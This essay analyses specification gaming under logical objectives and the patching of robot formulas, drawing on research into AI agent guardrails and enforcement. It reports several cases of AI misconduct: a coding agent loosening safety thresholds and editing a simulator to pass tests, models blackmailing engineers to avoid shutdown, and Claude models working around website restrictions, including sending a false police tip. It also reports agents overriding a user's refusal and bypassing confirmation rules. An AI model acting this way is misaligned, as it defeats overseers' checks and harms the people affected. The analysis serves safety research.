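Neth considers a less demanding policy of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then trying a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, but that can be hard to judge when the damage is delayed or has other causes. For a courier, the policy means having someone walk the route after each delivery and amend the formula. The next section discusses the difficulties with this practice.

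### True-or-false objectives

The swap argument requires a score that can always increase. With a logical objective, the score can increase only while the probability of satisfying the formula is below its highest attainable value. Suppose a robot has 10 hours to divide between delivering a parcel and watering plants that the formula does not mention. If six hours are enough to guarantee delivery, the remaining four cannot raise the probability. The first theorem then fails because some optimal states have healthy plants, and whether the robot waters them depends on how it breaks ties. If instead h hours of work deliver the parcel with probability 1 − 2^(−h), every additional hour raises the probability. The last four hours raise it from 0.984 to 0.999, so the robot spends them on delivery and does not water the plants.

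Once the robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1, it therefore has no further incentive to sacrifice conditions the formula doesn't mention. It has no incentive to protect them either, but a second criterion can provide one by ranking the policies that reach probability 1. If the probability can approach 1 but never reach it, the formula behaves like the proxies in the theorem, at least where the robot can use resources to raise the probability in small steps.

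The model also assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, which gives the robot a reason to sacrifice each of them. This assumption may fail. In an office, destroying a vase in a room that the courier robot never enters would not make the delivery more likely to succeed. That can change when the robot gains new abilities. A courier that learns to open doors may find a shortcut through that room. In related advice to designers, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recommends extending evaluation to the new dimensions of quality that added tools affect, or else accepting a higher risk of reward hacking.

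The point about the size of the possible loss also applies to logical specifications. A satisfaction probability lies between 0 and 1, but this does not limit the value of what the robot destroys to raise that probability.

Cross and colleagues' definition of catastrophe helps separate the two routes to harm. A proxy is catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, drives human value to its minimum as the optimizer becomes more powerful. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the collision a score of 1 is catastrophic, even though it is wrong about only one state. When delivery is certain on either route, F delivered does not meet this definition, because it also gives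 the top score to harmless deliveries, so some optimizers will do no damage. Cross and colleagues note that such a proxy can still lead to bad outcomes with a particular optimizer.

### How much a formula would have to convey

Marklund and colleagues approach the question through information. They consider an agent that knows its environment and optimizes a score that depends only on outcomes. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, and ties are allowed, so the model covers a formula scored 1 or 0 on each run. They prove a lower bound on how many bits about the designer's preferences the score must contain for the agent's performance to be safe:

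bits ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures the distance between safe performance and the performance from optimizing an arbitrary score. If safe performance is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary score yields about 0.01, and a is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A formula of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, holds at most 800 bits.

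The theorem assumes that the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about their opinion of any other. This is far too pessimistic for an office, where a designer who dislikes a broken vase also dislikes the thousands of other outcomes that include it. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to groups of outcomes that people value equally, and argue that the bound can stay large in complex environments. But for the courier, "parcel delivered, nothing damaged" may be one such group that a capable robot can almost always reach. If so, a is near 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

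Their own example, which is closer to the worrying case, is a coding agent that manages an energy grid and has to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. There are too many such tricks to list in advance.

### Asking for enough probability

A designer can limit the pressure by requiring a satisfaction probability of at least p and using a second criterion to choose among the policies that qualify. In the garden example, both routes qualify at p = 0.95. If the second criterion is route length and the shorter route crosses the flower bed, the robot still tramples it. If the criterion is to change as little as possible, which a later section examines, the robot takes the path.

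The threshold also has to suit the environment. With p = 0.975, always taking the path no longer meets the threshold, but a robot that can randomize could reach exactly 0.975 by tossing a fair coin between the routes, and it would trample the bed half the time. For "stay safe for 1,000 steps", a threshold of 0.9 requires a failure rate of about 0.000105 per step, which is almost the whole tenfold cut. A threshold of 0.35 requires no cut but allows failure in most runs. Thresholds work better for repeated checking, where p = 0.99 lets the robot stop after two checks.

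*Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, a 2025 paper, applies a related approach to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes a primary objective while keeping secondary criteria above set thresholds. For the courier, this would mean maximizing the chance of delivery while limiting the chance of breaking the vase. The thresholds protect only the criteria they cover, so maximizing the primary objective can still damage anything else.

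### Discounted temporal logic

Littman and colleagues developed a version of LTL in which each operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. This makes learning feasible by making "always" less all-or-nothing, but it does not reduce an agent's incentive to violate conditions the specification doesn't mention, and it can create such an incentive where there was none.

Suppose F delivered has a 1% chance of expiring at each step before delivery. The 10-step corridor then succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the 14-step detour with about 0.87. The two routes tied without expiry, but now the robot takes the corridor, where the vase is. For "always safe", an expiry chance of 0.001 per step makes the requirement last 1,000 steps on average. Drastic precautions are still worthwhile, because cutting the failure rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 per step raises the satisfaction probability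 from about 0.50 to 0.91.

The same paper shows an agent taking advantage of a prohibition that has ended. In a small grid world, the agent must avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one, and then go to a green one. It walks around a wall of blue cells to reach red, then goes straight through the wall to green because the formula no longer forbids blue. This is correct behavior if whoever wrote the formula meant the prohibition to end at red, and a side effect if they didn't think about the second half of the trip.

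### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

A satisficer, as the economist Herbert Simon defined it, takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. The most extreme action also exceeds the threshold, so this definition does not exclude it. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* therefore proposes agents that aim for an exact expected value. With a true-or-false objective, however, the target would be an exact probability of satisfying the objective, which an agent can reach by sometimes failing on purpose. For example, a courier can deliver with probability 0.95 by crossing the flower bed in 97% of runs and staying at home in the other 3%.

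*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) generalizes the target to a set of acceptable values for several quantities at once. Some of these can be probabilities of events, so an author could require that the probability of delivery be at least 0.95 and the probability of a broken vase be at most 0.01. At each step, the agent picks a candidate action by any rule and mixes it with other actions so that the expected totals stay inside the set. In a known environment where no state can recur, the algorithm guarantees that the agent meets any achievable target.

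The vase is safe in this scheme if the author names it. Otherwise its safety depends on the rule for picking candidates. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* describes the project behind this work as exploratory and expresses hope for general safety criteria that do not depend on particular human values. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. By this criterion, a broken vase is slightly preferable to an intact one, because an intact vase can still break at many different times. They also suggest staying close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, which protects the vase if people walk around it. They warn against fully optimizing such criteria and recommend choosing with some randomness.

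Quantilizers rely on randomness more directly. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected value and picks at random from, say, the top 10% of a base distribution. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. If human couriers cross the flower bed in one delivery out of 1,000, a quantilizer based on their behavior crosses it in at most one out of 100, while a maximizer crosses it every time. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to build such agents. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization do better than acting without information, even if the proxy contains very little information about what people want. The theorem does not specify how much optimization is the right amount.

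Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not only the planning that would do harm. How much they reduce performance depends on the task. In the garden example, settling for less than the maximum loses one delivery in 100. For the robot that must stay safe for 1,000 steps, a policy that keeps the original failure rate fails in 63% of runs, compared with 10% for the policy that takes every precaution.

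## Patching the formula after each exploit

An author who can't list every harm in advance can send the courier out anyway, look at what it broke, and add a clause about it. People fix most software this way. For a logical objective, the cycle has four steps:

1. The planner computes the best policy for the current formula, and the robot carries it out.
2. Someone notices an outcome they dislike.
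3. The author writes a clause that this run violates and joins it to the formula with "and".
4. The planner computes the best policy for the longer formula, and the cycle starts again.

If φᵢ is the formula after i patches and ψᵢ is the new clause, the next formula is φᵢ₊₁ = φᵢ ∧ ψᵢ. A new clause can only remove traces from the set that satisfies the formula, so the bad run cannot return, at least if the planner's model of the world is correct. But the clause gives no information about the run that now ranks highest. Patching is attractive because it needs only someone who recognizes damage, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme for updating a proxy needs someone who can compute where resources would do the most good.

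### Four routes

Suppose the courier can reach the addressee by four routes, all certain to succeed, and the planner picks the cheapest one that satisfies the formula.

| Route | Cost | What the robot breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | Vase |
| Reception | 11 | Lamp |
| Meeting room | 12 | Mirror |
| Loading bay | 18 | Nothing |

Under F delivered, the robot takes the corridor and breaks the vase. The author adds G vase_intact, and the planner switches to reception, where the robot breaks the lamp. Adding G lamp_intact sends it through the meeting room and into the mirror. Only after a third patch, G mirror_intact, does it use the loading bay. (Someone has to replace each object between runs. With the vase still in pieces, G vase_intact would be false from the first step, and no route could satisfy the formula.)

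The author could have responded to the broken vase with G nothing_broken, where "nothing_broken" is true as long as every object in the office is whole. The robot would then have used the loading bay on its second run, and the lamp and the mirror would have survived. The vase would also have survived if the author had included that clause from the start.

Suppose n harmful strategies score above the best harmless one. If each patch excludes only the strategy the robot just used, the robot does harm n times before its first harmless run. If each patch excludes k of the remaining strategies, the robot does harm n/k times, rounded up. For example, with thirty harmful strategies and patches that each exclude five, it does harm six times.

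Harmful strategies that score below the harmless one don't count toward n. While the loading bay is open, for example, the planner never chooses a fifth route that costs 25 and floods the basement. An author can therefore reduce n without changing the formula. If the staff clear the loading bay so that the route through it costs 10.5, only the corridor scores better, and n drops from 3 to 1.

The planner takes the easiest harmful route first and moves to the next easiest after each patch, regardless of how severe the harm is. The worst harm may well come first, and some harms leave nobody able to write another patch.

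### The nearest unblocked strategy

The online encyclopedia Arbital has many pages on AI alignment. One of them, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, argues from three premises that this pattern is foreseeable in capable AI systems. The nearest unblocked strategy is the behavior most like the forbidden one among those the new prohibition does not cover.

- The agent searches for whatever best meets some criterion. If behavior X came out on top, X had some property that made it score well, and forbidding X does not change how the agent scores that property. Behaviors similar to X often share it, so the search is likely to land on one of them.
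- The domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbors of X. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense. A programmer who wants to keep an agent out of the center can go through the whole game and confirm that no other square does almost the same job. Nobody can do that for every chemical or trick that would serve the same purpose as heroin.
- Nobody can give the agent an exact definition of what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its idea of a good position.

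If all three conditions hold, each time the agent's options expand, it will probably prefer the most recently forbidden behavior, changed just enough to get around the prohibition.

Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers catch the plan and add a penalty of 100 units for administering heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalize administering any prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one that isn't on the list. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do this, then to pay humans instead. They extend the penalty to anyone who gives people such drugs against their will, with an exception so that the AI won't try to shut down the nicer parts of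 psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After the programmers penalize persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to helping with the garbage and seems to behave well until it is too capable for them to edit. It then finds that it can alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

A large enough gain in happiness could outweigh the penalty of 100 in this story. A formula would differ only in that no gain could outweigh a violated clause, because the violation makes the whole formula false. A clause forbidding heroin would still allow cocaine.

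The example is a thought experiment, and its argument depends mostly on the premise about definitions. An agent that fully understood "low-value" could follow the single instruction "do X, but not low-value X", which would need no patches. Arbital replies that short words can have complicated meanings. "Poisonous" is one word, but it covers a very complicated set of molecules, and a handful of labeled examples would not be enough to define that set. Arbital concludes that AIs should be limited to approved categories of behavior, rather than allowed to do anything that is not on a blacklist. The next section examines this idea.

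One commenter on the article agrees that maximizing X subject to ad hoc penalties looks doomed, and so doubts that anyone will build such a system. The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space anyway. The commenter's doubt is less persuasive for logical objectives, because planners that maximize the probability of satisfying an explicit formula already exist, and adding a clause is the obvious way to correct them.

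A practical example dates from the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line, which the rules allowed but nobody had done except in desperation. The directors changed the rules to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. The two tricks were fairly similar, since both got damaged ships out of the way.

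### When the cycle ends

If the set of routes is fixed, patching must end, because each patch removes at least one route. A finite vocabulary also limits the number of patches, but the limit may be too high to be useful. If each patch ruled out one complete description of the final state, the courier's formula could need 393,216 patches to protect just the vase and the fire door. If each patch instead protects one of the 20 propositions for the whole run, as G vase_intact does, 19 patches protect every proposition except "delivered". That number is manageable, but the patches prevent only harms in which one of those 19 propositions becomes false. They do not enforce a rule about order, such as knocking before entering, or prevent a scratch on the floor that no proposition describes.

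The cycle also stops when people fail to notice a harm. If nobody looks behind the reception desk, the formula stays at F delivered and G vase_intact, the robot breaks a lamp on every delivery, and the formula's author can't tell this from success.

Longer cycles are more likely to end on a harm that nobody notices. Suppose each harmful strategy has a 0.9 chance of causing damage that somebody would notice, independently of the others. The cycle reaches the harmless strategy only if every harm is noticeable. For the three harmful strategies in the office, the probability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. For 30 harmful strategies it is about 0.04, so the process will almost certainly settle on an unnoticed harm. If each patch removes five strategies, only six harms have to be noticed, and the probability rises to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Broad clauses therefore prevent damage and also leave fewer chances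 to miss it.

Developers can also look for harm earlier. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which the AI company Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. One problem it found was the kind of misconduct seen in earlier research, where models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

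A finished cycle of patching can start again when something changes. After the third patch, an upgrade might let the robot open doors, which adds a route through the archive. This route has a cost of 13 and knocks over a shelf of files. None of the three clauses forbids that, so the planner switches from the loading bay to the archive. G nothing_broken would have ruled out the new route. In Arbital's story, each new round likewise follows an increase in the AI's abilities. A robot can also satisfy some formulas by making their assumptions about the environment false, which a later section covers.

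### Why synthesis tools can use the same loop

Computer scientists use a very similar loop in counterexample-guided synthesis. One program proposes a solution, and a second program, the checker, searches for an input on which the solution fails. The first program adds that input to its list of test cases and proposes a new solution.

For example, a robot that must brake before reaching a wall needs 1, 3 or 6 cells to stop from speeds 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The proposer always offers the smallest braking distance that works for the speeds on its list. It first offers 0, and the checker returns speed 1. It then offers 1, which fails at speed 2, and 3, which fails at speed 3. When it offers 6, the checker finds no failure. There were three failures, as with the courier, but nothing hit a wall. Because the checker covers every speed, finding no fourth failure proves that 6 cells are enough.

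The checker can do this because it has a specification to check against, namely that the robot stops before the wall. When an author patches a formula, the specification itself needs repair, and it has to be judged against the author's intention, which software cannot access. A model checker will correctly confirm that the reception route satisfies F delivered and G vase_intact, because the broken lamp violates the author's intention but neither part of the formula.

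Simulation partly solves this problem. If the author watches each new policy in a simulator before the robot runs it, the first few harms happen only in simulation. But someone still has to notice them, and the simulator has to include the lamp.

### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed having the agent learn from its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and so on through ever more specific colors. The robot could instead treat the prohibitions as examples and infer the general behavior they are meant to rule out, which is presumably breaking vases. Some generalization is unavoidable, because even the first patch must cover white vases in any place and light.

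A broad patch can still miss similar exploits when the right category isn't clear. A child scolded for breaking a white vase knows not to break blue ones either, because vases are an obvious category. Engineers usually know their systems well enough to write patches that cover more than the exploit they saw. The programmers in the happiness example did this, but each of their patches still allowed a similar exploit.

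Armstrong hoped that an agent given enough varied patches could infer restrictions that resemble none of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. It is an open question whether any practical number of patches is enough for this. According to Arbital, a set of human-labeled examples probably won't be.

In the office example, the robot could infer the wrong rule from the patches. The first two patches forbid breaking the vase and the lamp. Both fit the rule "break nothing", but if the vase and lamp are glass, they also fit "break no glass". The narrower rule would protect the mirror but not the shelf of files.

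Learning methods that prefer simple rules will often get this right, since "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". The same preference is harmful when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" explains the reward more simply than any description of what those people care about. Armstrong also saw the danger that an agent that learns from human corrections might learn to manipulate the humans who make them.

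### Guardrails in agent skills

The best recent evidence on lists of prohibitions comes from AI agents that follow rules in ordinary language. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that such an agent loads for a particular job. Many skills include safety rules, called guardrails. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected all 13,433 skills on the OpenClaw marketplace in March 2026. They kept 402 that had explicit safety rules, handled sensitive resources, could change something in the world and included runnable code.

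Their tool turns each rule into a forbidden pattern of events, such as a path from a user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A language model then writes requests that an honest user might make and keeps varying them to get closer to the pattern. An agent carries out each request three times in a sandbox, and the tool checks the recorded events for the pattern. It found violations in 120 skills (29.9%), including 26 previously unknown violations in skills already in use. A separate language model had rated every guardrail as well written in 46 of the 120 skills.

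Incomplete scope is one of the six recurring defects that Li and colleagues describe. A skill for managing remote servers requires confirmation before the agent adds a host, but not before it removes one, generates keys or changes file permissions. A smart-home skill protects its on, off and toggle commands, but not a general-purpose command that controls the same devices. When a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, it used the general-purpose command and unlocked the door without asking for confirmation. Li and colleagues observe that agents apply guardrails literally and carry out anything outside their stated scope, however sensitive.

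These lists have the kind of gap that the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts, but the study does not follow any skill through successive repairs, so it provides no evidence of how long a patch cycle lasts. It gives no count for incomplete scope. The 29.9% does not measure how often skills fail in everyday use, because the tool searched for failures in skills chosen for their risks.

The tool can test the rules that a developer wrote, and it adds a few general ones about credentials, deletion and remote execution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when any other guardrail is missing from the specification. This limitation separates patching from synthesis.

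### Restrictions that models worked around

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains as Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

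Each such episode resembles one round of the patch cycle, except that the restriction was already there rather than added as a patch. The task still favored a result, the restriction blocked the direct way to it, and the model found another way. How often this happens is unknown. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs, and that its review was still going on. The company is changing its training, and it has cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Cutting access is a much broader patch than a rule against each workaround.

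A harm can go unnoticed for months by the people it affects. On July 18, a Claude model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reports that the police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

### From rules in words to formulas

Some of this evidence does not apply to formulas. In one skill that Li and colleagues tested, the agent asked for confirmation before sending an email, the user refused, and the agent sent it anyway, reasoning that the user had already supplied the details. A language model can misread or disregard a rule, but a planner with a correct model of its environment never chooses a policy that violates a clause if some policy is certain to satisfy the whole formula.

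The gaps in scope do carry over to planners. If a formula covers only on, off and toggle, a planner could still use the unprotected smart-home command. A language model might infer that a rule about one command should cover another, but a planner works from the formula alone, so an author who patches formulas should expect no such help.

Translating a rule into logic can also open a gap that the original wording did not have. "Deletions require confirmation" might become

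(G not delete) or (not delete U confirmed),

which permits a run with no deletions, or one in which a confirmation comes before the first deletion. Once the user has confirmed, the formula is satisfied, and the agent may delete everything else without asking again. The repair is to add a clause that makes the same requirement start afresh after every deletion, and an author who hasn't thought of this will probably find out from the second missing file.

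## Whether what is not mentioned is allowed or forbidden

Under patching, all behavior is acceptable until someone writes a clause against it. Arbital's proposal would instead limit AIs to approved categories of behavior. The two approaches differ in their default, the rule for everything the author did not mention. Let φ be the author's formula and A a list of the facts that the agent may change.

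- Under the permissive default, a run is acceptable if its trace satisfies φ.
- Under the restrictive default, a run is acceptable if its trace satisfies φ and every proposition outside A keeps its initial value at every step.

The standard semantics of LTL is permissive. A restrictive default can also apply to actions, in which case the robot may do only what A lists.

Suppose the courier's list contains only "delivered", "holding" and "at_desk". The restrictive default accepts four of the 524,288 final descriptions that satisfy F delivered, because it fixes the 17 unlisted propositions and leaves only "holding" and "at_desk" open. The vase is intact in all four, whereas the permissive default allows it to be broken. However, if the addressee works on the third floor, the robot has to press the lift button, which makes "lift_called" true. No acceptable run then delivers the parcel, so the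 planner reports failure and the robot stays where it is. If the author adds "lift_called" to the list, the planner still fails, because the lift doors also have to open and "lift_open" is not listed. With both additions, the robot can deliver the parcel but is still not allowed to break the vase.

A list of permitted actions could be shorter, since one entry for pressing the button covers everything that pressing it causes, but it protects less for the same reason. The courier robot can't deliver anything without permission to drive, and that permission also lets it drive into the vase. To prevent this, the author would need a narrower entry, such as driving only where the floor ahead is clear. The advantage of an action list is that software can enforce it by checking each command, without a model of the command's effects.

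### Weak and strong permission

Georg Henrik von Wright drew a matching distinction in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). An act has weak permission if no norm forbids it. It has strong permission if the authority's norms also cover it, roughly because the authority considered the act and decided to allow it. If the specification is only F delivered, the courier has weak permission to break the vase. An author who lists the lift button gives the courier strong permission to press it.

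Von Wright at first treated permission as simply the absence of a prohibition. He later considered this a serious error, partly because nobody can list every conceivable act. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions develop, as when the courier learns to open doors, so there are always some acts whose status an authority has never considered. Von Wright does not count a weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, as a norm.

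The rule "anything not forbidden is permitted" can settle the status of all these acts without listing them. The opposite rule, "anything not permitted is forbidden", leads to a contradiction. If no norm mentions an act, neither doing it nor refraining from it is permitted, so both are forbidden. Von Wright avoids this by forbidding only *doing* what lacks permission, which makes refraining permissible. A list of permitted actions for a robot needs the same fix, so the designer has to choose something that counts as refraining, such as standing still, and always allow it. This choice can still cause harm, since a robot that stands still in front of a fire door blocks it.

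Legal theorists disagree about whether the permissive rule fills gaps in the law. Joseph Raz argued that where no law applies, it is true by definition that whatever is not prohibited is permitted, so no gap remains. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, rejects this argument, drawing on *Normative Systems* (1971) by Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. If "permitted" means only "not prohibited", Raz's rule is a tautology and cannot turn an unregulated case into a regulated one. A duty on judges to protect people in unregulated cases would need another source, such as a decision by a legal authority.

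Bulygin also insisted on separating norms from statements about norms, in a debate over legal gaps that Navarro (2013) analyzes in *Lagunas, permisos y discreción*. "Nothing forbids breaking the vase" is a statement about the courier's formula, and it can be true even if nobody has made a decision about the vase. But a planner searches all traces that satisfy the formula, so weak permission has the same effect on its search as strong permission.

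Weak permission can also result from a conflict between norms. In an example from *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has ranked the rules, neither conclusion follows, so an ambulance has weak permission both to enter and to stay out. The paper also discusses Australian credit law, which works like a restrictive default for a single activity, because it prohibits credit activities in general and a licence provides the permission.

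Anyone who keeps a list of strong permissions has to decide what each entry implies. For instance, permission to press the lift button might or might not include permission for the doors to open. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) developed a logic for systems in which agents may act only with permission. It derives implicit permissions from the designer's explicit ones. Such inference could keep the list short, but a wrong inference would permit something the designer never meant to allow.

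### Errors under each default

Under the permissive default, a forgotten clause can lead to damage while the formula still counts as satisfied, and somebody has to notice the damage before the formula can be patched. A forgotten permission under the restrictive default usually means that the parcel doesn't arrive. This error is easier to find and correct because the planner fails before the robot moves, and it can search for additional changes that would make delivery possible.

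The default also affects how much the author of a specification has to write. A permissive default requires the author to think of everything that could go wrong, while a restrictive one requires a list of everything the task needs, which is much shorter for a delivery. The advantage is less clear for an open-ended job such as software development, where the necessary steps are hard to foresee and each missing permission interrupts the work. After enough interruptions, people may start granting broad permissions such as "move any object", which would put the vase at risk again.

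A missing permission can also go unnoticed. If the building has a ramp, a courier without permission to use the lift might take the ramp and spend 30 minutes on each delivery instead of 12. The parcels still arrive, so nobody looks for a missing permission.

### Capability lists for language-model agents

The same choice arises for AI agents that act through software tools. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an email agent and a monitor that checks a log of its actions. The log's vocabulary covers only receiving and sending email, and the rule is that after reading a message from ABC, the agent replies unless ABC is a no-reply address. If the agent reads the message, leaks a password, and then replies, the monitor detects nothing, because nobody has modeled password leaks as bad.

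One of their remedies is a default-restrictive model, in which the agent may take only actions that someone has modeled and allowed. They also describe capability permissions, which limit an agent to certain classes of action. If this agent may only read and answer email, the system can flag the leak as out of scope even though nobody wrote a rule about passwords.

This works only if the enforcement software can detect the leak as a separate action. If the agent puts the password in the text of its reply, it uses only the capabilities on its list. That case needs a rule about information, such as Barke and Murali's example that forbids external messages derived from confidential sources. Other examples prevent an agent from gaining permissions by delegation. A subagent may hold only capabilities that its parent held when the subagent was created, and nobody may use a capability after it is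 revoked.

Each capability also has to be narrow enough. In the smart-home skill that Li and colleagues tested, the agent unlocked the front door with a general-purpose command. A list of allowed commands would not have stopped the agent from unlocking the door if the list included that command.

### AGENT-C

Rules for agents can be permissive even when their enforcement is strict. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present AGENT-C, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules about their order. In a retail example, the agent may look up an order only after it has found the customer's ID by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The system checks each call before it runs:

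1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. AGENT-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logic.
3. A solver checks whether some continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the call runs. Otherwise AGENT-C discards it and has the model try again, up to a set limit.

With open-weight models, AGENT-C can back up partway through generating a call. With closed models, it has to prompt the model again.

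Kamath and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service. The table gives their results for 115 ordinary retail tasks and 17 adversarial ones, in which the user tries to get the agent to do something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy, and utility is the share that both follow it and complete the task.

| Model | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility, ordinary tasks | Harm, adversarial tasks |
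|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 with AGENT-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Averaged over ordinary retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per task with AGENT-C and 333 seconds without it.

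The rise in utility shows that strict enforcement need not make an agent less useful. However, the perfect safety scores don't rule out damage that the policy doesn't cover. A run counts as harmful only if the agent both violates the policy and completes the harmful task, so an agent that always follows the policy gets a harm score of zero.

Most of AGENT-C's rules are conditional. A "Before" rule requires a suitable call to one tool before every call to another. If the agent never calls the second tool, it satisfies the rule automatically. A tool that appears in no rule may therefore run at any time. The English version of the retail policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before *any* task, but the rule for order lookups covers only that one tool, so the developer needs a similar rule for each of the others. If a tool's rule is missing, the agent can use that tool without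 confirming the customer's identity.

The agent can still use only a fixed set of tools, a restrictive default that applies even though the rules are permissive. A developer who wants the rules themselves to be restrictive can add one rule per unapproved tool, forbidding all calls to it. Someone then has to update these rules whenever the set of tools grows.

Enforcing a restrictive default on facts is harder than enforcing one on tools, because the software has to observe every fact that should stay the same. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, point out that recording the full state of an open-ended environment at every step is often impractical. Their evaluator checks LTL formulas and observes only the facts those formulas mention. In one example, a script creates an unauthorized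 directory that a later step deletes. The evaluator catches this because a formula refers to the directory, whereas a check of the text log and the final state would miss it. The evaluator would have missed it too if no formula had referred to the directory.

### Asking which features may change

An agent can start by treating whatever is not mentioned as forbidden, then ask for the permissions it needs. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that knows how its environment works but not everything the user cares about. The robot divides the features of the environment into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. It treats an unknown feature as locked until the user answers a question about it.

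In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet. Others involve opening a door and, in some cases, moving one of two boxes that may contain something fragile. The robot could ask about every unknown feature, but that would be tedious for the user, so it first works out which ones could matter:

1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
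2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The best plan now moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too.
3. It continues with other combinations of relevant features locked, until it has covered them all and no new ones appear.

The algorithm identifies four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan would change them. The four features have 16 combinations of locks, but the algorithm can skip 11. For example, if the best plan with the carpet locked does not touch the second box, locking that box as well does not change the plan.

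Suppose the robot may ask only once, about at most k features. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best safe plan after the user answers question q, when c is the set of unknown features that the user would in fact allow the robot to change. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)],

where q′ is any other question about k features. It measures how much better another question could have turned out in the worst case. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

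Suppose the courier robot can take a ramp that is known to be safe and takes 30 minutes. The lift would take 12 minutes and a route through the fire door would take 20, but the robot has permission for neither. If it asks about the lift, the worst case is that the lift is locked and the fire door is free. The robot then takes the ramp, when asking about the door would have saved 10 minutes. If it asks about the fire door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the lift is free, and the regret is 18 minutes. It should therefore ask about the lift, which has the smaller worst-case regret.

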